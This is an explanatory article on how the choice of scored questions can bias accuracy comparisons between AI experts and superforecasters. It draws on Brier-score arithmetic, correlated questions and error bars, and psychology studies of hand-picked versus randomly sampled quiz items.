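# Question selection bias in forecasting comparisons between AI experts and generalists

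## The two groups and the questions they are scored on

People who want forecasts about where artificial intelligence is heading can ask AI experts or generalists. AI experts know the subject through research, technical, economic or policy work on AI. Generalists have a record of accurate predictions across many topics, mostly unrelated to AI. Several research teams have asked both groups the same questions and compared their scores once the answers were known. Each study sets its own criteria for who counts as an AI expert.

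Comparisons between AI experts and generalists may suffer from question selection bias, because researchers can score only a limited set of questions. If that set favors one group, that group may win even though it would not have won on AI questions in general.

AI experts and generalists can disagree widely about the danger from AI, so it matters whose forecasts people believe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs many of the studies comparing them, once brought together 22 people who disagreed about this danger. The worried side, all of them domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical side, mostly "superforecasters" (generalists with the very best records), put it at 0.12%. The institute recruited these people because they disagreed, so the gap is wider than one would expect between typical members of the two groups. Nobody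 can score a forecast about 2100 today, so people may try to decide whom to believe by comparing the groups' records on questions with known answers.

### Where superforecasters came from

The word "superforecaster" dates from a series of forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining probabilities from crowds. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. It recruited volunteers through email lists, professional societies, alumni associations and word of mouth, and invited the top 2% in each experimental condition to become superforecasters the following season (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd Prediction Systems*). *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*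 (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that they stayed accurate over hundreds of questions, year after year, instead of slipping back towards the average as they should have if their success had been luck.

The skill is real, at least on questions of the sort IARPA supplied. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) describes these as the geopolitical and economic questions that US agencies put to their own analysts, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. Others concerned pandemics, changes of national leader and international negotiations. Atanasov and colleagues count 482 resolved questions over the four seasons, with a median duration of 82 days; the middle half ran for between 40 and 153 days. People therefore earned the title of superforecaster by correctly predicting world affairs a few months ahead.

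It is uncertain how far that applies to AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, repeats the familiar finding that subject experts often forecast poorly in their own field, but adds that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to another.

### One question, scored

A forecasting question needs an event or a quantity, usually a date, and a rule for what counts as the answer. The organisers write the rule in advance, and resolution means using it to settle the answer.

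In 2022, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity and asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

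The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Treating each group's figure as a single forecast:

- superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.955
- domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.835

Both scores are much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have earned, but the experts' score is the better of the two. If AI had fallen short, the superforecasters would have done better, scoring about 0.0005 to the experts' 0.0074. The IARPA tournaments added the squared errors on "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a two-answer question but doesn't change the ranking.

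A Brier score means little on its own. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive, so the only useful comparison is with other forecasters on the same questions.

How a question resolves can depend heavily on the wording of its rule. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) concerns the same contest, but the July 2025 results did not settle it because Google and OpenAI had used systems that were not open source. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on two outside bodies, the IMO Grand Challenge Committee and XTX Markets, for verification. A similar contract on the betting site Polymarket relied on two AI mathematics prizes. Its last trades listed on Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* priced "No" at 99.9 cents on the dollar, so a forecaster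 who was right about the technology could have lost money on it. The mathematician Terence Tao, in remarks collected in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), warned that the meaning of "gold" changes with the test conditions, including how long the system gets, what tools it may use, and whether somebody picks the best of several attempts.

### Four filters

A question can affect either group's score only if someone thinks of it, someone writes a workable resolution rule for it, researchers put it to both groups, and the answer is known before they compute the scores. Many questions about AI fail at least one of these conditions.

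Forecasting questions are limited by what their writers can imagine. The medal question existed because people had been talking about the Olympiad for years. In July 2025, though, many observers were impressed less by the medal than by OpenAI's statement that it had used a general-purpose language model, without tools, writing its proofs in ordinary language. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* treats this as a far bigger deal than the medal, and includes a remark by OpenAI's Noam Brown that the result surprised many of the company's own researchers. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) plays down the medal because the five problems that the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. On either account, the medal was an imperfect measure of what people wanted to know. Someone who had foreseen the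 method in 2022 would have earned credit only if a question writer had also foreseen it well enough to ask about it.

Each question also needs a rule for how it resolves. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance: some questions resolve cleanly but may not matter much, while others plainly matter but are hard to resolve cleanly. "When will artificial general intelligence arrive?" is of the second kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a person might mean by its arrival: what AI can do, whether organisations have put it to work, and whether society has changed as a result. The forecast depends heavily on which meaning is chosen. In one survey the paper cites, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines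 that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

When a topic is hard to define, a question writer can drop it, choose one narrow definition, or let a judge decide. The 2022 tournament included a question that used a judge: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. The question has a decent chance of resolving without dispute, but forecasters had to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as progress in AI.

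The survey with the 2047 median also shows how a question can fail to reach both groups. Its organisers asked AI researchers only. However well or badly those dates hold up, there is no matching set of superforecasters' answers, and so the survey cannot help to decide who is better. An open forecasting site can have the opposite trouble, with plenty of forecasts and no sure way to tell which came from experts. (A standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Introducing LEAP* surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public together, which deals with this filter though not with the others.)

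Finally, early scores cover only the questions that have already resolved. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored its 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The AI questions among them covered benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and other signs of technical progress. The questions that will not resolve until 2030 include labour force participation in rich countries, the share of US output that comes from software and information services, and the Bostrom question. The early AI score therefore covers what AI can do but not yet its effects on the economy. It is quite possible that one group understands the technology better and the other understands how slowly economies absorb it, in which case the early score would mislead. Sarma and colleagues complain more generally that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration, meaning whether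 events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

### What makes the selection a bias

Losing questions biases the comparison only when the remaining questions differ from the lost ones in how well one group does relative to the other. If a quarter of the questions were lost at random, the result would be noisier, but the researchers would have no reason to think it favored either group.

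To say that a result leans, one has to say what it leans away from. The target population of questions is the full set about which a study's authors want to say who is more accurate. It might be every question about benchmark scores over the next two years, or every question about AI that a finance ministry would care about; the same 40 scored questions could represent the former well and the latter badly. Write *D* for the generalists' average Brier score minus the experts' average, so that a positive *D* means the experts did better. Then

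question selection bias = *D* on the scored questions − *D* on the target population,

counting only the part of the difference that comes from how people chose the questions or how the questions came to be scored. Luck in a small draw also opens a gap, but luck fades as the set grows. A thousand questions that have passed through the same filters will lean about as much as forty did.

Bias in who takes part is separate from question selection bias. It changes which people each group's average is based on, and it would remain even if both groups answered every question in the target population.

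### The 2022 review

The belief that generalists beat experts spread well before anyone had much evidence about AI. Leech and Yagudin reviewed the studies behind it in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, which the consultancy Arb Research published in March 2022. They were 99% confident that practised forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. They found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts, and complained about the quality of those. In the study they rated best, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. In others, the experts had goals besides accuracy or were too few to produce a good combined prediction. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did roughly 3% better.

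Many people who repeat the claim are thinking of a specific figure, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. A newspaper column spread the figure in 2013. The study usually cited for it, by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues, covers 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. It compared the Good Judgment Project's best method for combining forecasts with the analysts' internal prediction market, where participants trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities. These are not quite the groups described in the 30% claim. The project's method had an average Brier score of 0.15, against 0.23 for the analysts' market (lower is better). The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of its forecasters did notably worse. Leech and Yagudin concluded that the project's advantage came partly from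 its method of combining forecasts, which gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards 0 or 1.

Comments under the review weakened the claim further. Tim Oliver pointed out that the winning method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters, and the reviewers amended their text. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, confirm in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that they have no data comparing superforecasters alone with the analysts. They still defend the company's methods, arguing that a superforecaster market the following year did about as well as the winning method. In a footnote, they add that 161 questions ran that season and that they do not know which 139 also went to the analysts. The other 22 may not matter, but even in the field's most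 famous comparison, no one can tell from those figures whether including them would have narrowed or widened the gap.

Christian Ruhl raised the possibility that the intelligence analysts may have been answering questions outside their specialities. The tournament questions ranged widely and participants chose which ones to answer, so a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been guessing at the price of the rouble. On this view, the 30% figure is rather weak evidence about how well experts forecast in their own field, and the reviewers agreed. Gavin Leech later found a similar problem in Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Its main experiment compares specialists with other specialists working outside their area, though many people, Leech included, had remembered the book as showing that top generalists match experts.

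Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the studies contain no superforecasters, so they can't be strong evidence against superforecasters either. That seems right, and it leaves the general claim more unproven than refuted. Two years after the review, Atanasov and colleagues still repeated it, citing Goldstein's study for the statement that elite forecasters beat analysts who had access to classified information.

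Leech and Yagudin leaned weakly towards the experts for forecasting AI itself. They gave 40% to the idea that knowledge might help significantly in a complex field like machine learning, and that it might be better to look beyond generalists to competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting. Their main reason was that predicting how AI's abilities grow with the size of the system probably requires some understanding of how such systems work. This was an argument about the subject rather than an empirical result, and they said they were short of data.

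## How the mix of questions can decide which group wins

Leech and Yagudin's reason for leaning towards the experts applies to some AI questions more than others. Someone who understands how language models work may well have an edge in predicting next year's test scores. It is less clear that this knowledge helps predict how widely people will use AI or pay for it. If the experts' edge varies by question type, the overall result depends on how many questions of each type the researchers scored.

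### The gap as a weighted average

Sort the scored questions into types. Let *D*₁ be the gap *D* on the first type, still positive when the experts did better, and let *w*₁ be that type's share of the scored questions. The overall gap is then

*D* = *w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + …

with the shares adding up to 1.

Suppose experts lead by 0.04 on benchmark questions and generalists lead by 0.02 on adoption questions. With 30 benchmark questions and 10 adoption questions, the experts' overall lead is 0.75 × 0.04 − 0.25 × 0.02 = +0.025, so they win. With 10 benchmark questions and 30 adoption questions, it is 0.25 × 0.04 − 0.75 × 0.02 = −0.005, so the generalists win, even though neither group's accuracy on either type of question has changed. Experts win overall when benchmark questions make up more than a third of the set, and generalists win when they make up less.

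Changing the share of each question type can reverse the overall result only if each group leads on at least one type. Reweighting results by type corrects only part of the bias, because the questions within a type may still be unrepresentative of that type.

The 2022 tournament seems to be a mild example of the question mix affecting the result. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. But on four AI benchmarks, the experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen, but the superforecasters were closer.

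A clearer case comes from a comparison of superforecasters with AI systems instead of human experts. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasting, has "dataset" questions, which software generates from series such as share prices and conflict counts, and "market" questions taken from forecasting sites. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, but none ranked above them on market questions until July. In between, the answer to "have the machines caught up?" depended on which half of the test one looked at. The institute's explanation is that language models are well suited to looking up data and working out base rates, while market questions often need judgment about one-off events. (The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024,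 so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment.)

The share of questions on each topic is often accidental. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a table of 6,402 ForecastBench questions by topic. Security and defence has 3,353 questions, nearly all from a single database of armed conflicts, while science and technology has 259. A forecaster's unweighted average score on these questions would mostly measure how well they predict conflict counts.

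The scoring method also affects how much each question counts. In the IARPA tournaments, forecasters could update every day, and the organisers averaged each question's daily scores before averaging across questions. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain that this made every question count equally, whereas averaging all the daily scores in one step would have given long-running questions the most weight. Both methods are defensible, and they can produce different winners.

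The Brier score also allows forecasters to gain a larger lead on some questions than on others. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% on all the coin-flips, for an average score of 0.125. Another gives 5% on every rare event but cuts the average error on the coin-flips from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.1. The second forecaster wins, even though the first has perfect foresight on half of the questions. The first would win only if rare events made up more than about 68% of the set.

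### The break-even rate

The mix can matter even when all the questions are of one type. Suppose generalists always say 10% and experts always say 30%. If an event happens, the generalists score (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and the experts (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, so the experts are better by 0.32. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.01 and 0.09, so the generalists are better by 0.08. One event that happens therefore makes up for four that don't, so the groups tie when one in five happens.

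| Events that happen, out of 40 | Generalists' average | Experts' average | *D* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (10%) | 0.09 | 0.13 | −0.04 | Generalists |
| 8 (20%) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | Tie |
| 12 (30%) | 0.25 | 0.21 | +0.04 | Experts |
| 16 (40%) | 0.33 | 0.25 | +0.08 | Experts |

The 20% is the midpoint of the two forecasts, and the same rule holds for any pair. Call the generalists' forecast *g* and the experts' forecast *e*, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The gap on one question is

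(*g* − *y*)² − (*e* − *y*)² = 2(*e* − *g*)(*y* − *m*), where *m* = (*g* + *e*)/2.

Over many questions with the same two forecasts, the average gap is 2(*e* − *g*)(*h* − *m*), where *h*, the share of events that happen, replaces *y*. The group with the higher forecast wins if *h* is above the midpoint *m*, and the other group wins if *h* is below it. They tie if *h* equals *m*.

Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives the algebra behind this. If an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is the same for every forecaster, so the forecast nearer to *p* does better on average, and two forecasts do equally well on average when *p* is halfway between them.

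Break-even rates for long shots can be very low. On the 2022 question about the Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters gave 2.3% and the experts gave 8.6%, so the midpoint is about 5.5%. Over a long list of events with those same forecasts, the experts would win if more than about one in 18 came true.

In the 10%-and-30% example, the question writer decides the winner. Each group gives the same forecast on every question, so the result depends only on what share of the events happen, and the writer affects that by asking about likely or unlikely milestones. In a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament for forecasting bots, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "yes". On a set like that, the 30% group would win by about 0.05. On a list of possible catastrophes of which one in 20 happens, the 10% group would win by 0.06.

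Real forecasters do adjust to the question, but the writer's influence survives. Suppose a benchmark score will reach 62% by the end of the year. The groups give these chances that it will pass various thresholds:

| Threshold | Generalists | Experts | Outcome | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 85% | Yes | +0.14 |
| 60% | 35% | 70% | Yes | +0.33 |
| 70% | 15% | 50% | No | −0.23 |
| 80% | 5% | 25% | No | −0.06 |

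Both groups give lower probabilities to higher thresholds, but the experts' probability is higher at every threshold. The experts therefore win on every threshold below 62%, where the answer is "yes", and the generalists win on every one above it, where the answer is "no". A question writer who asks only about 50% and 60% will find that experts understand AI better, while one who asks only about 70% and 80% will find the reverse. Writers can create this bias without intending to favor either group. For example, a writer who expects fast progress may choose higher thresholds because they seem more interesting, which favors the generalists if progress disappoints.

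People can also choose the questions after learning the answers. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes how examining forecasts only after a disaster gives forecasters a reason to always predict disaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a supermarket where nobody questions the strawberry forecast until the strawberries run out by midday. Forecasts examined only on such days look too low even if they are well calibrated. Discussion of AI seems prone to this, since people look for whoever predicted a breakthrough after it happens, but rarely check forecasts when no breakthrough comes. If we score only events that happened, the 30% group beats the 10% group, with a Brier score of 0.49 against 0.81 (lower is better), however rare such events are. Questions that resolve early can have a similar effect even if nobody selects them by outcome.

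### Questions on which the groups agree

The expression 2(*e* − *g*)(*y* − *m*) is zero whenever the groups give the same forecast. Both then get the same score whatever the outcome, so the result is no evidence about which group is better.

Questions on which the groups nearly agree are almost as uninformative as those on which they fully agree. Suppose the true chance of each event is 30% and the experts say exactly that. If the generalists say 10%, the experts' expected lead is (*e* − *g*)² = 0.04 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 from luck. It takes about 84 independent questions for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error, the typical effect of luck on the average. If the generalists say 28%, the expected lead falls to 0.0004 and the standard deviation to only about 0.018. The disagreement is a tenth as large, but the number of questions needed is a hundred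 times larger, about 8,400.

A simulation in Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* shows that moderate differences in accuracy can take many questions to detect. It compared a forecaster who always knew the true probability with one whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. The worse forecaster still won about 24% of the time over 50 independent questions.

Only the differences between scores matter for the comparison, so researchers should calculate the gap on each question first and base their error bars on those gaps. *ForecastBench* (2024) gives the example of a model that beats another by the same tiny amount on every question. Because some questions are much harder than others, the two models' separate error bars could overlap almost completely, yet a question-by-question comparison would always find the better model. Pairing also helps in less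 extreme cases: if two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them by question halves the variance of the difference, according to the formula for paired comparisons in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

Questions on which the groups agree are still useful. If the groups agree on 90% of the questions a finance ministry cares about, the ministry would probably lose little by consulting the wrong group. Dropping those questions would make the average gap between the groups look about ten times as large. Whether to include them depends on whether the aim is to find out which group is better or how much the difference matters.

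### When many questions amount to few

The figure of 84 questions was calculated by assuming that the questions were independent, but AI questions often are not. For example, a new training method could raise scores in mathematics, coding and science within a few months, and a group that had expected slow progress would then lose on all three.

Suppose a study has *n* questions and the gaps on any two of them have the same correlation *r*. The variance of the average gap is then 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the questions were independent. An independent set with the same variance would contain

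effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

questions. For 20 questions and *r* = 0.5 this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more of the same hardly helps: 100 such questions count as 1.98, and no number of them can count as more than 1/*r* = 2. Even with a correlation of 0.1, 100 questions count as only about nine. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the same sort of ceiling for somebody combining estimates from sources whose errors are related.

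If the forecasts are fixed, as in the 10%-and-30% example, the correlation between the gaps equals the correlation between the events. Rewording some questions in the negative ("Will AI fail to reach 60%?") doesn't reduce the correlation between the gaps, because the outcome and both forecasts flip and each gap stays the same.

Nobody has a good figure for *r* on AI questions, though scores on different AI benchmarks are clearly correlated. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single underlying component captures about half of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks. Using 0.73 in the formula would be a mistake because these are correlations across models, and Epoch AI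 notes that a wide spread of release dates pushes them up, since a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at nearly everything. Forecasters of both kinds can see that general rise coming, but *r* depends on how far the surprises are shared, which could be much less than 0.73.

Still, it would be rash to assume that *r* is near zero. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a higher probability than superforecasters to the actual outcome on all four AI benchmarks. That is decent evidence for the experts if the four outcomes were separate surprises. But if they mostly reflected one surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, the evidence is closer to what a single win would provide.

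Politics has similar hidden variables. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting American policy for 2025 from September 2024. An honest forecaster averages over both possible election winners, while a gambler who assumes that one candidate will win and answers every question accordingly has a good chance of coming top. A group of experts who sincerely expect rapid AI progress is in much the same position as the gambler, because their confidence will improve their scores on many questions together or on hardly any.

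### Error bars and clusters

With 20 questions and *r* = 0.5, an error bar calculated as if the questions were independent is too narrow by a factor of √10.5, or about 3.2. A reported margin of ±0.05 should then be about ±0.16, so a lead of 0.10 would fall within it. Miller found a correction of similar size on a reading test with several questions about each passage, where allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. On another such test, the increase was only 10%.

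*ForecastBench* acknowledges that its significance tests treat questions as independent and so may overstate confidence in its rankings. It draws questions from many fields and sources, which eases this concern somewhat. The concern is greater for a study confined to AI.

Researchers often calculate error bars with a resampling method called the bootstrap. They draw questions at random from their own set, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new set of the same size. They recompute the gap between the groups, repeat this thousands of times, and use the spread of the results to estimate how much the gap could vary by chance. If they draw questions one at a time, 20 variations on one theme count as 20 separate pieces of evidence. They can avoid this by drawing whole clusters of related questions, so that the variations enter or leave each new set together.

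Deciding what counts as a cluster takes judgment, because two questions might share a benchmark, a company or a deadline. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the choice should depend on the study's design, including how the sample was drawn, rather than on correlation alone. On that view, researchers who first picked ten topics and then wrote five questions on each should resample topics, because their evidence about topics in general comes from ten draws.

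Clustering by topic does not account for a surprise that affects every topic. If all the questions concern AI in 2025, a bootstrap cannot show how a different year would have gone. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new forecasting date, so that no single big event is still unknown on every forecasting date.

Besides affecting the error bars, related questions can give one event too much weight in the scores. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) points out that duplicating an event increases its contribution to a forecaster's measured accuracy, and suggests giving each block of related events equal weight. Metaculus gave some questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament lower or higher weights to counteract possible correlations. Removing those weights left the same ten bots on top and only swapped eighth and tenth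 place.

### Bias and noise

Luck can distort a comparison even when the questions are well chosen. In Aldous's simulations of 100-question tournaments, a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was off by 15 only about three-quarters of the time. First place is an even less reliable guide to accuracy. With 300 contestants ranging from perfect to 30 points off, the winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate, because the best forecasters all gave nearly the same answers and some of the worse ones had lucky errors. The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable mistakes. A first-place finish by a superforecaster or an AI expert is therefore rather weak evidence of how accurate either group is.

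More independent questions reduce this kind of noise. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that when 200 forecasters compete for prizes on ten questions, the top three may owe their places as much to luck as to skill, and that with a much larger pool of questions, skill matters more than luck. Miller's formulas also imply that more questions reduce noise, but they assume that the questions are drawn at random from a larger population. If filters have removed some kinds of question, the formulas show how precisely a study has measured the gap between the groups only on the kinds that remain.

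In the earlier example, the generalists always say 10% and the experts always say 30%. If 25% of the events in the target population happen, the experts are better by 0.02 across that population. But if the study's sample leans towards unlikely events, and only 15% of the events in its questions happen, the generalists lead by 0.02 on those questions. The question selection bias is then −0.04.

With 40 independent questions from the filtered pool, the study would typically find a generalist lead of 0.02 with a margin of error of 0.045, which is too wide to tell which group was better. With 4,000 questions, the margin of error would shrink to 0.0045, and researchers would confidently conclude that the generalists had won. With 300 independent questions drawn at random from the target population, the experts would come out ahead about 98% of the time.

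## Laboratory studies of hand-picked and randomly sampled questions

The last calculation assumed that researchers could draw questions at random from the target population. Psychologists have done this with quiz questions, and their experiments show fairly directly how hand-picking questions can change a conclusion about people's judgment. The experiments mostly measure overconfidence and don't compare two groups. Overconfidence is how far people's average confidence in their answers exceeds the share they get right.

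### Brunswik's demand

The idea goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. As Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) explain in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, he accused his colleagues of a double standard because they scrutinised how experimenters sampled people but generalised from whatever tasks the experimenters had invented. Brunswik wanted experimenters to sample tasks too, preferably at random, from the environment to which they meant to apply the results. He called this representative design.

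In a 1944 study, Brunswik had an experimenter follow a student through her daily life for four weeks, stop her at random moments and ask her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at. This produced 180 situations that nobody had picked for being interesting, but he conceded that he had not precisely defined the population they came from.

The choice of tasks may also affect how experts appear to think. A review by Dhami and colleagues describes a 1978 study in which seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of pigs. The experts seemed to use nine or more traits when rating invented pigs, described on paper by artificial combinations of 11 traits, but fewer than three when rating photographs of real pigs. The study used only eight photographs, too few for a statistical analysis to pick out many traits, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. Of seven looser comparisons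 in the review, four found that realistic cases changed how participants appeared to reason, and three found no difference.

### Quiz questions and random cities

By the 1980s, psychologists had found overconfidence on general-knowledge quizzes so often that many regarded it as a basic flaw in human judgment. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) suspected that the quizzes were responsible. They gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 50 questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The students also answered 300 questions about which of two West German cities had more inhabitants. The researchers listed all 65 cities with more than 100,000 people, drew 25 at random and used every possible pair. After each answer, the students stated their confidence on a scale from 50% (a guess) to 100%. A second experiment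 used 97 new students and a new random sample of 21 cities.

| Experiment | Questions | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hand-picked quiz | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 |
| First | Random city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 |
| Second | Hand-picked quiz | 56.2% | 71.6% | 15.4 |
| Second | Random city pairs | 75.3% | 78.1% | 2.8 |

In the first experiment, students who said they were 100% sure were right 72% of the time on the quiz and 91% of the time on the cities. Warning them about overconfidence did not change their confidence, and offering a prize for the best performance did not reduce it.

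Peter Juslin reached a similar conclusion in a 1994 paper, attributing overconfidence to the informal way experimenters pick questions from almanacs. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reports that both his study and the Konstanz study found a bias close to zero on randomly sampled items. People answered between 70% and 80% of those items correctly.

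### Why surprising questions mislead

Gigerenzer and colleagues think that people who don't know an answer rely on a cue. One cue to a German city's size was whether it had a football team in the top division. When only one city in a pair had such a team, that city was larger 91% of the time. A student who had learned this from experience could reasonably be about 91% confident in choosing that city.

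Now suppose a quiz writer has 100 such pairs. The writer keeps all nine in which the cue fails, because the answers are surprising, but only 21 of the 91 in which it works, because the rest seem dull. The student will get 21 out of 30 right, or 70%, while still being 91% confident. The student knows as much as before but now looks 21 points overconfident.

A question writer can favor misleading questions without intending to trick anyone. "Which is farther north, New York or Rome?" is a good quiz question because nearly everyone wrongly says New York, while comparing Berlin with Rome would be too easy. The Konstanz students seemed to expect misleading questions in a quiz. After each block of 50 questions, they estimated how many they had answered correctly. Their estimates were off by only about one for the hand-picked questions, but were about nine too low for the city questions.

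Hand-picking questions can also change which of two groups looks better. Suppose an informed group follows a cue that works 80% of the time and assigns 80% probability to the answer it suggests, while an uninformed group always says 50%. On a random sample, the informed group's average Brier score is 0.16, against 0.25 for the uninformed group. On a set chosen so that the cue works only half the time, the informed group does worse, scoring 0.34 against 0.25, even though its knowledge is useful in general. A set that left out the cases where the cue fails would instead exaggerate the value of that knowledge.

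Like overconfidence, the finding of hindsight bias depends on how questions are chosen. Hindsight bias is people's tendency to believe, after learning an answer, that they would have known it. Dhami and colleagues report a 1997 experiment by Anders Winman in which 14 of 20 participants claimed more correct answers in hindsight than they had managed in foresight when the questions were hand-picked, compared with three of 20 when the questions were randomly sampled.

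### Some overconfidence survives

The Konstanz experiment had a weakness: the quiz and the city questions covered different topics. To check whether this mattered, the researchers selected 50 city questions that were as hard as the 50 quiz questions. Overconfidence returned, at about the level seen on the quiz. They took this as evidence that selection was responsible, not the topic. But the result fits equally well with hard questions producing overconfidence however they are chosen.

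Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky made that argument in 1992. They drew pairs of US states at random and asked people which state in each pair had the larger population. Average confidence was 75%, but only 68% of answers were correct. Overconfidence was greater on harder topics, such as which state had the higher voting rate. *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) then examined some 25 data sets that Juslin's own group had compiled, all based on random sampling. In the five where people got no more than 65% right, they were overconfident by 7 points on average. In the four where they got more than 78% right, they were underconfident by 5 points. Brenner and colleagues concluded that difficulty was the main cause and that random sampling had no proven effect beyond making the questions easier.

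They also pointed to overconfidence in predictions about cases that nobody had picked to be tricky, including doctors' predictions of pneumonia and economists' forecasts of recession. For forecasting, at least, this seems a better objection than the one about US states. As evidence on the other side, Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates in which people were less overconfident about upcoming basketball games than about quiz questions, even though they got more of the games wrong. If difficulty alone caused overconfidence, they would have been more overconfident about the games. The experimenters also couldn't have picked games for their surprising results, because the games hadn't been played yet.

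### The 2000 review

Juslin and colleagues tried to settle the argument by collecting 130 independent samples from studies with two-answer general-knowledge questions. They counted a sample as representative only if the original researchers had drawn its questions at random from a defined population, which left 35 representative samples and 95 others. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but people got 72% of the questions right in the representative samples and 64% in the others. Overconfidence was therefore about 1 percentage point in the representative samples and 9 points in the others.

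To control for difficulty, the reviewers then looked only at sets on which people got less than 70% right, and matched hand-picked and random sets by accuracy. With accuracy at 65% in both, overconfidence was 10 points on the hand-picked sets and 5 on the random ones. So selection seems to matter apart from difficulty, though people were still about half as overconfident on the random sets.

The reviewers argued that some of the remainder is a statistical artefact. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so if a sample happens to contain unlucky items, measured accuracy will be too low and measured overconfidence too high. People will then look overconfident on hard sets even if they are perfectly calibrated. Random errors in using a scale that stops at 50% and 100% have a similar effect. In 17 representative samples from the reviewers' own laboratory, overconfidence originally rose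 by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. After they corrected for both problems, it rose by 2 points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They advised caution about this figure because it depends on one correction applied on top of another. They were also defending a theory they had helped to develop, and the studies differed in many ways besides how people chose the questions.

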